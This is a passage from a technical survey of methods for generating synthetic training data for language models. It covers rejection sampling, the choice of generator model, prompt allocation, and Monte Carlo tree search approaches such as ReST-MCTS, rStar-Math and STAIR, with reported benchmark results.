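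The two studies conflict, because Guo and colleagues went up to 32 examples per original question and still found no benefit. A likely reason is the difficulty of the subject. A model can easily write a sound grade-school problem, but a new graduate-level physics question may be ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. Chan and colleagues found that the student's accuracy fell by about 15% when Llama 2 7B wrote the questions instead of a newer model. Rephrasing existing questions depended much less on the choice of model but was generally less effective.

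A developer can check for this problem by having a strong model answer a sample of the new questions several times. If its answers to the same question often conflict, the questions may be faulty or too hard for the teacher, and generating more responses to the original questions would be safer.

### Changing the sampling or the filter

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a better procedure could get more out of the same questions and teacher. Their standard procedure sampled at a temperature of 1.2 and kept correct responses. They compared it with sampling at lower temperatures, selecting the most dissimilar responses, giving the teacher a random persona in the prompt, leaving the data unfiltered, and rewriting wrong responses to correct them.

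None of the eight variants consistently improved on plain rejection sampling. In mathematics, their average differences from it ranged from a loss of 0.99 points to a gain of 0.35. The variants did change the data as intended. For instance, personas made the physics responses more varied, but the student's best score fell by 0.84 points.

A temperature of 0.6 came closest to a real benefit. It raised scores by 0.9 points over the standard procedure in two further mathematics experiments, one with a different student and one with a different teacher, but made no difference in physics. A temperature near zero lowered the Llama student's mathematics score by 2.3 points, probably because the responses to each question were too similar.

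The result for unfiltered data is more surprising, given the earlier finding that a student's gain on programming problems fell almost linearly as the share of correct programs fell. In physics, removing the filter raised the share of wrong responses from 3.3% to 43.2%, yet the student scored 0.31 points higher. Removing the filter also brought back questions that the teacher rarely answered correctly. With only the filtered dataset's questions, 15.4% of the responses were wrong and the student scored 0.51 points lower, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Based on the programming results, that many errors would lower the score by about one point, so the two studies are roughly compatible.

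Other researchers also found little benefit from filtering a strong teacher's answers. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers for each test and kept half, chosen either by a filter or at random. For mathematics, random selection gave an average score of 41.6%, while selection by a GPT model that checked the answers gave 40.0%. Some filters did slightly better than random selection for code and science, but none clearly beat keeping all 63,200 answers. Chan and colleagues saw no significant gain from removing wrong database queries, even when they kept the number of examples equal.

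A stricter filter can lower student performance if it removes too many responses. In an experiment on questions about dates, *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) compared students trained on responses that reached the right answer with students trained on responses that a person had also checked for correct reasoning. The first group scored 5% to 11% higher, which the paper attributes to a trade-off between the quality and quantity of reasoning samples.

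Filtering therefore seems most useful when the generator is often wrong. If nine responses in ten are already correct, a filter has few errors to remove, and it may remove the hard questions along with them.

### More attempts from a cheaper generator

A smaller generator can produce several responses with the compute a larger model needs for one. Bansal and colleagues used this to argue against always using the strongest available generator. They compared Gemma2-9B with Gemma2-27B, which has three times as many parameters. By the rule of $2P$ FLOPs per token, three responses from the 9B model take as much compute as one from the 27B model if the responses are equally long.

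The smaller model is more likely to solve a given question at least once if

$$1-(1-p_{\text{small}})^3 > p_{\text{large}}$$

where the two probabilities are the success rates of a single attempt. If the larger model succeeds half the time, the smaller one needs a success rate of only 21%. If the larger model succeeds 10% of the time, the smaller one needs 3.5%. Multiplying both budgets by ten doesn't change which model is ahead on a question, though the difference shrinks once both are almost certain to solve it.

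Bansal and colleagues tested this on MATH by comparing one response from the larger model with three from the smaller one, and then ten with 30. The smaller model's coverage was 11% higher at the low budget and 6% higher at the high budget. It also produced 86% and 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem, respectively. However, a larger share of its solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, with a difference of 7% when the researchers read 50 solutions from each model.

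They then trained three students on each dataset for an equal number of steps. The smaller model's data gave better results for all three:

| Student | Relative gain at the low budget | Relative gain at the high budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% |

The last row is the most striking, because the 27B model improved more when trained on a weaker model's solutions than on its own. According to a judge, students trained on the smaller model's data reached right answers through wrong reasoning no more often than the others. On grade-school problems, the gains were smaller, and at the high budget the 9B model did equally well with either dataset.

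Further experiments showed that making more attempts helps both because the model solves more problems and because it finds several solutions to each. With 30 attempts per problem, training on one correct solution to each problem worked better than training on the results of a single attempt, and training on every correct solution worked better still.

The cheaper model's advantage was larger when Bansal and colleagues matched the models by price instead of FLOPs. In August 2024, one response from Gemini 1.5 Pro cost as much as 35 from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The 35 Flash responses covered 81% of the problems, compared with 61% for the single Pro response, and students trained on the Flash responses did better than those trained on the Pro responses by a relative 10.9% to 31.6%. Five Flash responses still produced better students than the Pro response, at about a seventh of the price. These comparisons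 depend on one company's prices at one time, so they are a weaker guide to how much compute the models use.

### When there is no answer key

The argument for a smaller generator depends heavily on being able to discard its mistakes. When Bansal and colleagues removed the answer key from the MATH experiment, at least 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong. The larger model's data then produced slightly better students, even when a language model filtered the solutions and reduced the share of wrong ones to about 25%.

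The Gemini results were more robust. Flash data still produced better students than Pro data at equal cost, whether the solutions were unfiltered or filtered by a judge. Without a filter, however, additional attempts add errors as well as coverage, and two of the three students did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35.

Results were mixed for code, where unit tests checked the responses. At the low budget, two of the three students did better with the smaller Gemma model's data, and the third did about equally well with either dataset. At the high budget, where both generators had similar coverage, the Gemma-7B student learned more from the larger model's data. The training set had only 324 problems, so this is weak evidence either way.

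Bansal and colleagues also tried 5,000 general instructions, which have no single correct answer. Students trained on 35 Flash responses per instruction did better on IFEval than students trained on one Pro response, with a relative gain of 12.8% for the 9B student. IFEval checks whether a response obeys explicit requirements, such as a word limit, so the experiment doesn't show that the students' responses were safer or gave better advice.

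### What a stronger generator adds

Guo and colleagues' results seem to contradict the case for a low-compute generator, because their stronger teacher produced better students. The Qwen student reached 39.8% in mathematics with 16 responses per question from DeepSeek-V3.1, but only 33.8% with 32 from Qwen2.5-72B, so twice as many examples didn't make up for the weaker teacher here.

Both results can be true because the studies control for different quantities. Guo and colleagues compare teachers at the same number of correct examples, which leaves out the fact that the weaker teacher needs less compute. Bansal and colleagues sample three solutions from the smaller model for each one from the larger model. When they instead took one solution per problem from each model, the smaller model's data produced worse students, consistent with Guo and colleagues' later study.

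The ceiling $P_\infty$ suggests how the two effects combine. Extra attempts from a low-compute generator are most useful while the data still lacks many skills that generator can reach. Once its curve flattens, further attempts add little, and a stronger generator can supply skills that the low-compute one never shows. The shrinking gains in the Gemma experiments fit this account, but none of the experiments here compared two generators at equal compute until their curves crossed.

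A stronger generator doesn't always use more compute. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen2.5-72B uses all 72 billion. By the $2P$ rule, DeepSeek-V3.1, the stronger model, needs about half as much compute per token, although its total compute also depends on the length of its responses.

The model with the best benchmark scores is not always the best teacher. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) introduced AgoraBench to measure teaching ability separately. Six generators each wrote 10,000 examples in each of nine settings, and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the unfiltered data. They then measured how much the training closed the gap between this base model and Meta's instruction-tuned version. The table covers the three settings in which generators answered supplied prompts. Prices are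 in dollars per million output tokens.

| Generator | Average benchmark score | Gap closed: mathematics | Gap closed: code | Gap closed: instructions | Average gap closed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.7% | 28.5% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 10.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 29.0% | 44.5% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 15.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 48.1% | 18.9% | 13.7% | 26.9% | 0.60 |
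| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 31.7% | 35.4% | 4.9% | 24.0% | 1.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 23.0% | 37.1% | 4.5% | 21.5% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 27.6% | 25.8% | 5.0% | 19.4% | 0.055 |

Kim and colleagues find that problem-solving ability doesn't strongly predict teaching ability across all nine settings, which include writing new problems and improving existing examples. But when generators only answered given prompts, their ranking by average gap closed matched their ranking by benchmark score. The match didn't hold within individual subjects, where GPT-4o mini was the best mathematics teacher and Llama 3.1 70B taught code better than GPT-4o.

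Price matters more than these rankings suggest. Llama 3.1 8B closed more than half as much of the gap as GPT-4o did, at less than 1% of the price per token. In a separate test where generators wrote both the problems and the responses, 50,000 examples from GPT-4o mini beat 10,000 from GPT-4o in mathematics and instruction-following, at less than a third of the cost. This result supports using a cheap generator even without a filter, although part of the benefit may come from having more problems.

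The choice of generator mattered most for instruction following. GPT-4o closed at least twice as much of the gap as any other model when answering given prompts. Language models grade both tests here, so some of its lead may come from a style that the graders prefer. Still, developers of alignment data should be more cautious about choosing a cheap generator than the mathematics results alone suggest.

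Guha and colleagues found that a stronger model is not always a better teacher. DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, by 9%, 8% and 23% on three benchmarks of code and science. Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's mathematics responses averaged 44.2% across the eight benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for students trained on DeepSeek-R1's. QwQ-32B was also the better teacher for code. The most reliable way to choose a generator is to train a student on a small dataset from each candidate and compare the students.

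### More draws for harder prompts

A developer also has to divide the draws among the prompts, and giving each prompt the same number produces more correct responses to the easy ones. With 16 draws each, a prompt with a 90% success rate yields about 14 correct responses, while one with a 10% success rate yields one or two.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this imbalance in MetaMathQA, a widely used mathematics dataset. The hardest level had the most problems in the original training set, but 51.1% of them received no new response. Responses to the hardest problems made up only 10.5% of the new examples.

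Tong and colleagues tried two remedies. The first collects 40 correct responses to every question. The second collects correct responses in proportion to the question's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest questions and at least one for each easy question. Both stop after a maximum number of attempts at a question. The generator was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which could solve over 99% of a set of 500 MATH problems with enough attempts.

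Each method produced about 590,000 examples. On average across six benchmarks, students trained on either dataset did better than students trained on the same number of examples from equal sampling. However, the methods didn't draw the same number of responses to get those examples, because hard questions take many more draws. Collecting 40 correct responses takes about 44 draws at a success rate of 90% and 4,000 at 1%. At the 35,000 responses per GPU hour that Tong and colleagues report, 4,000 draws take about seven minutes on one A100 GPU. Long reasoning traces from a larger model would take far more GPU time.

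Because false positives accumulate on the hardest prompts, sampling until each prompt has 40 accepted responses is safest with a reliable answer key.

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* divides a fixed number of draws among prompts differently, to make each training update less noisy. Its method, GVM-RAFT, estimates how often the current model solves each prompt and how strongly that prompt's responses would change the model's parameters. It assigns draws based on these estimates and repeats the process as the model learns.

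A simplified calculation shows why this is less extreme than collecting equal numbers of correct responses. If $n$ draws on a prompt with success rate $p$ yield about $np$ correct responses, the noise from that prompt is proportional to $g^2/(np)$, where $g$ is the typical size of the parameter change. For a fixed total number of draws, the sum over all prompts is smallest when

$$n \propto \frac{g}{\sqrt{p}}$$

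If two prompts have the same $g$ and success rates of 1% and 90%, the harder one gets about 9.5 times as many draws. Collecting equal numbers of correct responses from both would take 90 times as many draws for the harder one. In mathematics experiments, GVM-RAFT learned two to four times as fast as RAFT with equal sampling and reached higher accuracy. The same allocation brought similar improvements to GRPO, so its benefit isn't limited to training on correct responses.

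### Choosing prompts by the student's weaknesses

The methods so far measure difficulty by how often the generator succeeds. When the generator and student are different models, a question that is easy for the generator may still be hard for the student. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) therefore use the student's current state to choose which questions to build on.

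In each round, the student answers a set of existing questions. The developer selects 1,000 of them, a teacher writes a new question and answer based on each, and the student trains again on everything collected so far. The best selection rule overall, also one of the simplest, picks the questions where the student assigns the lowest average probability per token to its own answers, which is a sign of uncertainty.

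Kessler and colleagues compared selection methods on four mathematics and logic datasets, each with a different student model. Random selection needed between 33% and 100% more data to match the best method. Having the teacher judge the student's answers used far more teacher tokens and worked no better overall. Methods that also selected for diverse questions did little better than random selection.

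Reward model scores were an unreliable way to select questions. On the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, selecting questions with low reward did worse than selecting them at random. The researchers attribute this to the reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher.

Selection works here because batches of hard questions tended to produce harder batches of new ones, even though a single hard question often produced an easy one. Whole batches are therefore a better basis for judging this kind of selection than individual questions.

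A developer can measure the student's uncertainty without an answer key, and so could use it to rank alignment prompts too. But Kessler and colleagues tested only questions with definite answers. A student may be uncertain about the letter to a landlord only because many different replies would be good, and selecting such prompts would direct the budget to open-ended requests instead of requests the student handles badly.

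## How tree search builds training responses

Tree search evaluates partial responses, unlike best-of-N and rejection sampling. The method comes from game-playing programs, in which a search finds better moves than a neural network picks alone, and the network then trains on those moves.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called this cycle expert iteration. The "expert" is a slow search that finds a good move for one position at a time. The "apprentice" is a fast network trained to predict the expert's moves across many positions. The next search is stronger because it uses the apprentice to decide which moves to examine first. Both parts are necessary because, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out, a network can generalize to other positions but a search cannot.

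Anthony and colleagues tested the idea on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their first expert simulated 10,000 games before each move. After training on the expert's moves, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it without search. When the apprentice guided the search, the combination beat the original expert in 97% of games. Running the network made the search about half as fast, but a version of the original expert with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

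The researchers also trained one network to predict the move the expert chose and another to predict the share of simulations the expert spent on each move. Both predicted the expert's choice about equally well, but the second was stronger by about 50 Elo points, enough to win roughly 57% of games against the first. When two moves are almost equally good, their shares are almost equal too, so training penalizes the second network only slightly for preferring the move the expert didn't choose.

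Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the same cycle to chess, shogi and Go. For each position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability $p_a$ for every move $a$ and a value $v$, its prediction of the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The search produces improved move probabilities $\pi_a$ from its visit counts, and the game ends with an actual result $z$. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimizes

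$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

AlphaZero trains its network to predict the result of a game and to imitate the search. It started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. Most of the hardware produced training data, with 5,000 chips playing games and 64 newer ones training the network.

### Nodes, steps and outcomes in text

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, claims learning and reasoning beyond the human level only in the narrow domain of combinatorial board games. The rules of these games define the legal moves and determine who won. To apply tree search to text, a developer has to decide what counts as a move and how to score the result.

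*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual definitions for tree search on reasoning problems. A node is the question plus the reasoning so far, and a move is the next reasoning step. A branch ends when it reaches a final answer, and the reward depends on whether that answer is correct.

In a tree search on the question "A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?", the question is the root of the tree. The generator might begin with "The sale price is 80% of the original", "Call the original price x" or "20% of 40 is 8". The first two can lead to the right answer, $50. The third is true but tends to lead to a wrong answer, $48.

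The size of a step varies. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) treats each sentence as a step, while other systems use paragraphs. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), smaller steps allow more precise guidance but produce more branches and require more compute. The number of possible next sentences is practically unlimited, so the search covers only the few that the generator samples, whereas a chess program can list every legal move.

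### The four phases of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds the tree through many passes, each with four phases.

In **selection**, the search starts at the root and repeatedly chooses a child node until it reaches the edge of the tree. It has to balance steps with a good record against steps it has hardly tried. The standard rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees), chooses the child with the highest value of

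$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $w$ is the child's total reward, $n$ is its number of visits, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, $c$ is 1, and the search has made seven passes through the shirt question:

| First step | Correct answers | Average reward | Exploration bonus | Score |
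|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The sale price is 80% of the original" | 3 in 4 visits | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.45 |
| "Call the original price x" | 1 in 2 visits | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| "20% of 40 is 8" | 0 in 1 visit | 0.00 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The search chooses the second step, although the first has a better record, because two visits are little evidence. The choice depends on $c$. With $c = 0.25$, the value Anthony and colleagues used for their first expert, the first step would score highest, and with $c = 1.5$ the third would.

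In **expansion**, the generator writes several possible next steps from the selected node, such as "Then 0.8x = 40" and "Then x − 20 = 40", and the search adds them to the tree.

In **simulation**, the generator continues from one of the new steps to a final answer, and a verifier compares that answer with $50. This continuation is called a rollout.

In **backpropagation**, the search adds the visit and the reward to every node on the path back to the root. If the rollout is correct, "Call the original price x" now has two correct answers in three visits and a score of 1.50, so the next pass returns to it. If the rollout is wrong, that step's score falls to 1.17, and the next pass goes to the first step, which now scores 1.47.

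Many systems also take account of how likely the generator considers each step, as AlphaZero does with moves. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, replace the exploration bonus with

$$c \, p \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $p$ is the generator's probability for the step, adjusted to discourage long steps. If the three first steps have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their scores are 1.07, 0.76 and 0.13, and the search stays with the first. This saves compute on unlikely steps, but it also makes the search slower to discover a good step that the generator underrates.

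*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) estimates that MCTS with rollouts needs up to 20 million tokens for a single training example, costing up to hundreds of dollars. A developer can reduce the compute needed by training a model to score unfinished responses instead of running rollouts, as AlphaZero's network does for positions. A model that scores reasoning steps is called a process reward model, whereas an outcome reward model learns only from whether final answers are correct.

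### Three kinds of training data from one tree

The simplest data to extract are the paths that end in a correct answer. The developer fine-tunes the student on these and discards wrong and unfinished branches, as in rejection sampling. But correct paths from one tree often share their first steps, so ten of them may be less varied than ten independent responses. Anthony and colleagues avoided a similar problem in the board game Hex by taking only one position from each game.

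A tree also provides preference pairs for individual steps. Two children of the same node share everything written before them, so any difference in their values comes from the step itself and what tends to follow it. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of only the rejected step, whereas training on a pair of complete responses lowers the probability of every step in the rejected response, including the good ones.

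Xie and colleagues pair the child with the highest value and the child with the lowest at each depth of the tree, then train with DPO. They also use the visit counts to allow for wrong labels. If the search visited the preferred step $n^+$ times and the rejected one $n^-$ times, the loss treats the label as reversed with weight

$$\frac{1}{n^+/n^- + 1}$$

In the shirt example, the pair would be "The sale price is 80% of the original", with four visits, and "20% of 40 is 8", with one. The weight is 0.2, so the student learns the preference less strongly than it would from a pair with 40 visits and one.

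These labels depend heavily on having the right answer. Giving the search the reference solutions raised the accuracy of its training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%. The student, Mistral 7B, started at 28.9% on MATH and reached 32.2% without the reference solutions and 34.7% with them. Part of each step's value came from the model's own rating of its reasoning. Without a reference answer, the model rated a correct MATH solution above a wrong one only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. With an example answer in the prompt, it did so 77% of the time.

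The values in the tree can also serve as training labels for a process reward model. A step's value is usually estimated as the share of rollouts from it that reach the right answer. A cruder method counts a step as correct if any rollout from it succeeds. The step "Call the original price x" gets 0.5 by the first method and 1 by the second. Both estimates depend on the generator as well as the step. A strong generator may recover from a mistake, which gives the mistaken step a high value, while a true but unhelpful step like "20% of 40 is 8" may get a value of zero.

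The estimates are also noisy. If half the rollouts from a step succeed on average, an estimate based on 16 rollouts has a standard error of 0.125, and a label based on a single rollout marks the step as a failure half the time. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes a search that adapts the number of rollouts to the uncertainty about each step. The search produced 200,000 annotated reasoning traces for training a process reward model.

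Looking only for the first mistake also saves rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find it. If a solution with eight steps reaches a wrong answer, the search runs rollouts from the end of step four. If some succeed, the first mistake probably comes after that point, and if none do, it probably comes before it. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the step after three checks instead of up to eight.

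### ReST-MCTS and rStar-Math

ReST-MCTS combines these kinds of data in a repeated cycle. Zhang and colleagues designed it to reduce the number of responses that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which rejection sampling accepts. In each round, a process reward model guides the search. The generator then fine-tunes on the correct paths, and the process reward model trains on the values of steps on or near those paths.

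These values measure progress towards the answer as well as correctness. The value starts at zero, and after step $k$ it becomes

$$v_k = \max\left(v_{k-1} \pm \frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1},\; 0\right)$$

where $m_k$ is the number of steps still needed. The sign is plus if the tree contains a way from the step to the right answer, and minus otherwise. A correct four-step solution therefore has values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the third step is wrong, the solution still needs two more steps, and its value falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The search can use such values without finishing every branch.

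The researchers ran two rounds with three models that were small even by 2024 standards, using questions mainly from mathematics training sets. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH and the average over MATH, GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and C-Eval Hard (Chinese exam questions).

| Model | MATH: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Average: start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
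| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20.8 | 31.4 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 27.5 | 29.0 |
| Mistral 7B MetaMATH | 29.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 | 22.3 | 24.8 | 26.5 |
| SciGLM 6B | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.9 | 33.6 | 33.8 | 35.9 |

The averages rose in every round, which the researchers present as continuous self-improvement, but the individual test results are less convincing. On MATH, the test closest to the training questions, only Llama scored higher after two rounds than at the start. Llama also scored 30.0% on MATH before any training when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of its first-round gain may have come from learning the expected format. Mistral's higher average came largely from C-Eval Hard, where its score rose from 9.9% to 26.3%. The questions have four options, so Mistral went from well below chance to about chance.

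After the second round, each model's average was two to three points higher than with ReST-EM, which selects from independently sampled responses. The comparison matches the number of rounds but not the compute.

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar cycle on a much larger scale, with four rounds and millions of solutions to 747,000 mathematics problems. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), each step consists of an explanation in words and Python code, which the system runs to check the step. For the shirt question, a step might explain that the sale price is 80% of the original and compute 40 / 0.8. Running the code catches arithmetic slips and code that fails to run, but not faulty reasoning, since 40 + 0.2 × 40 also runs and gives the wrong price, $48. To catch that error, the search still needs the correct final answer.

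Guan and colleagues trained a "process preference model" to rank better steps above worse ones, instead of training a process reward model to predict a score for every step. Ranking suits noisy values because a few rollouts may be enough to tell a good step from a bad one, even when they are too few to tell a value of 0.6 from 0.7.

The system raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%, 4.5 points above OpenAI's o1-preview. It also solved an average of 8 of 15 problems on AIME, a competition for high school students. These results were striking for a 7-billion-parameter model in early 2025 but are far from the frontier now. Both results used search at test time, guided by the process preference model, so they overstate what the student learned to do in a single attempt.

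### STAIR: searching without a single right answer

Wei and colleagues find that tree search works best when a task's final result can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming. Safety training usually lacks such a check, so *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts MCTS to use the model's own ratings of safety and helpfulness instead of an answer key.

The starting models were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2 7B Instruct. GPT-4o wrote nearly 20,000 examples in which titled reasoning steps, including an analysis of possible risks, came before a final answer. Fine-tuning on these taught the models to reason about a request before answering, and to write that reasoning in clearly separated steps that the search could use. During the search, the model wrote four possible next steps at each expansion and made 200 passes per prompt. With about 10,000 prompts, each round of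 training used roughly two million rollouts.

After each rollout, the model rates its final answer. It grades helpfulness from 1 to 5 and classifies the answer as safe or unsafe. The system rescales both ratings to run from −1 to 1 and combines the helpfulness score $H$ and the safety score $S$ into the reward

$$R = S \cdot H + 2S = S(H + 2)$$

Suppose a user asks for a letter that will frighten the landlord into making a repair:

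| Response | Helpfulness $H$ | Safety $S$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm, effective letter without threats | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A refusal | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| A vague threat that achieves little | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A detailed, effective threat | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The researchers wanted the reward to have three properties. First, every safe response should score higher than every unsafe one. Second, helpfulness should raise the reward of a safe response and lower that of an unsafe one, because a more useful threat does more harm. Third, if either rating is held at a suitable fixed value, differences in reward should equal differences in the other rating, so that the search works as usual on prompts where only one of them matters. They prove which formulas have the second and third properties and choose a simple one that also has the first. It needs the term $2S$ to have the first property, because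 with $S \cdot H$ alone the refusal would score −1 and the vague threat 1.

Only final answers receive ratings, but backpropagation passes the rewards back to earlier reasoning steps. If checking whether the letter is meant to intimidate usually leads to safe, helpful replies, that step gets a high value. Starting to list the landlord's weaknesses probably gets a low one.

The researchers form preference pairs from steps that share the same preceding text. They keep a pair only if the difference in value between its steps exceeds one threshold and the better step's value exceeds another. The second threshold excludes pairs in which both steps are bad, which would teach the student to prefer a slightly less harmful plan. The student trains on the remaining pairs with DPO, and on a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning to preserve the format, then searches again on new prompts.

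The table shows the results of three rounds. StrongReject scores a model's resistance to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Two kinds of jailbreak disguise the requests here to get past the model's safety training. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of the model's replies that a judge prefers to GPT-4's.

| Stage | Llama: StrongReject | Llama: AlpacaEval | Qwen: StrongReject | Qwen: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
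| Original model | 0.41 | 25.6 | 0.38 | 20.1 |
| After fine-tuning on GPT-4o's examples | 0.65 | 31.2 | 0.74 | 20.3 |
| After search round 1 | 0.70 | 34.5 | 0.76 | 23.3 |
| After search round 2 | 0.80 | 36.2 | 0.81 | 24.9 |
| After search round 3 | 0.88 | 38.7 | 0.85 | 26.3 |

Both measures improved in every round, which is unusual because safety training often makes models less helpful. For example, ordinary DPO on the full conventional preference dataset reduced Llama's AlpacaEval score to 15.3. GPT-4o graded StrongReject, which is reassuring because the reward came from the model's own ratings.

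About half of Llama's total safety gain and three quarters of Qwen's came from the initial fine-tuning, before any tree search. The first round of search added the least. The training data included jailbreak prompts only in the second and third rounds, which may help explain why StrongReject scores improved more in those rounds.

Qwen's score on InfoFlow, a test of judgment about private information, fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the third round, and Llama's fell in both the second and third. The researchers attribute another method's low InfoFlow score to refusals of harmless questions, which may also explain these drops. They didn't test for such refusals directly, because they used only the harmful half of XSTest, a benchmark that also contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

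The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, support training on individual steps. The researchers trained Llama in three ways, using equal numbers of examples from the same trees. Each run started from the fine-tuned model, which scored 0.65 and 31.2. Training on step-level pairs raised the scores to 0.70 and 34.5, and training on pairs of complete responses raised them to 0.67 and 32.9. Fine-tuning on good complete responses lowered them to 0.62 and 28.1. The difference between the two kinds of pairs is modest, and most of the benefit over fine-tuning came from including rejected examples.

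Repeating the search with an improved model made a larger difference. Three rounds gave a StrongReject score of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for a single round using all the prompts. Training three times as long on the first round's data gave 0.67, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

None of these experiments removed the tree search or the safety reward. For comparison, the researchers could have sampled complete responses independently, scored them with the same reward and trained on the best and worst. Without that baseline, it isn't clear how much of STAIR's improvement came from searching over steps and how much from reasoning about risks, self-rating and repeated DPO.

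STAIR's trees also supplied most of the 70,000 pairs used to train a process reward model. These pairs could compare partial responses that began differently, as long as they had the same number of steps. When the reward model guided a search at deployment, Llama's StrongReject score rose from 0.88 to 0.94, about level with Claude 3.5, the best commercial model in the comparison.

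## Tree search and independent sampling at equal budgets

STAIR's experiments don't compare tree search with independent sampling, and such a comparison is fair only if both methods get the same number of tokens. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) compares them this way for answering questions, with a reward model choosing the final answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on the hardest MATH problems and on two years of AIME.

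| Model and test | Method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | Independent sampling | 39.3 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| | Plain MCTS | 33.3 | 40.6 | 43.0 |
| | Budget-guided MCTS | 39.3 | 46.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | Independent sampling | 63.2 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| | Plain MCTS | 61.9 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| | Budget-guided MCTS | 66.2 | 69.9 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | Independent sampling | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
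| | Plain MCTS | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| | Budget-guided MCTS | 7.2 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | Independent sampling | 15.6 | 16.1 | 18.3 |
| | Plain MCTS | 15.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| | Budget-guided MCTS | 15.6 | 18.9 | 18.3 |

Plain MCTS scored lower than independent sampling in all six MATH comparisons. On AIME, it scored higher in three comparisons, lower in one and the same in two.

As the tokens run out, the budget-guided version explores less and gives deeper nodes a larger bonus, so it finishes promising responses instead of starting new ones. It beat independent sampling in eight of the 12 comparisons and tied in three. But the budget includes only the generator's tokens. The 7-billion-parameter reward model scores every step of a tree but only the finished responses in independent sampling, so tree search used more compute than the table shows.

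### Why plain tree search often loses

Plain MCTS throws away the text of each rollout, even if it reached the right answer. In *FastMCTS*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this and other inefficiencies using Chinese high school mathematics problems. For the same number of generated tokens, their modified search produced 1.93 times as much correct text as plain MCTS and 1.34 times as much as independent sampling, so plain MCTS produced less correct text than independent sampling.

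Responses from a tree also share their beginnings. This saves tokens, but if a shared beginning contains a mistake, every response that continues from it is likely to be wrong. In *TreeRL*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that plain MCTS produced about twice as many different responses as independent sampling for the same number of tokens, but solved fewer problems.

Another disadvantage of tree search is that each pass depends on the results of earlier passes. A developer can generate sixteen independent candidates at the same time, which suits hardware built for parallel processing, while a tree needs many short rounds of generation. Li and colleagues keep the hardware busy by searching on thousands of prompts at once, but each tree still takes many rounds to finish.

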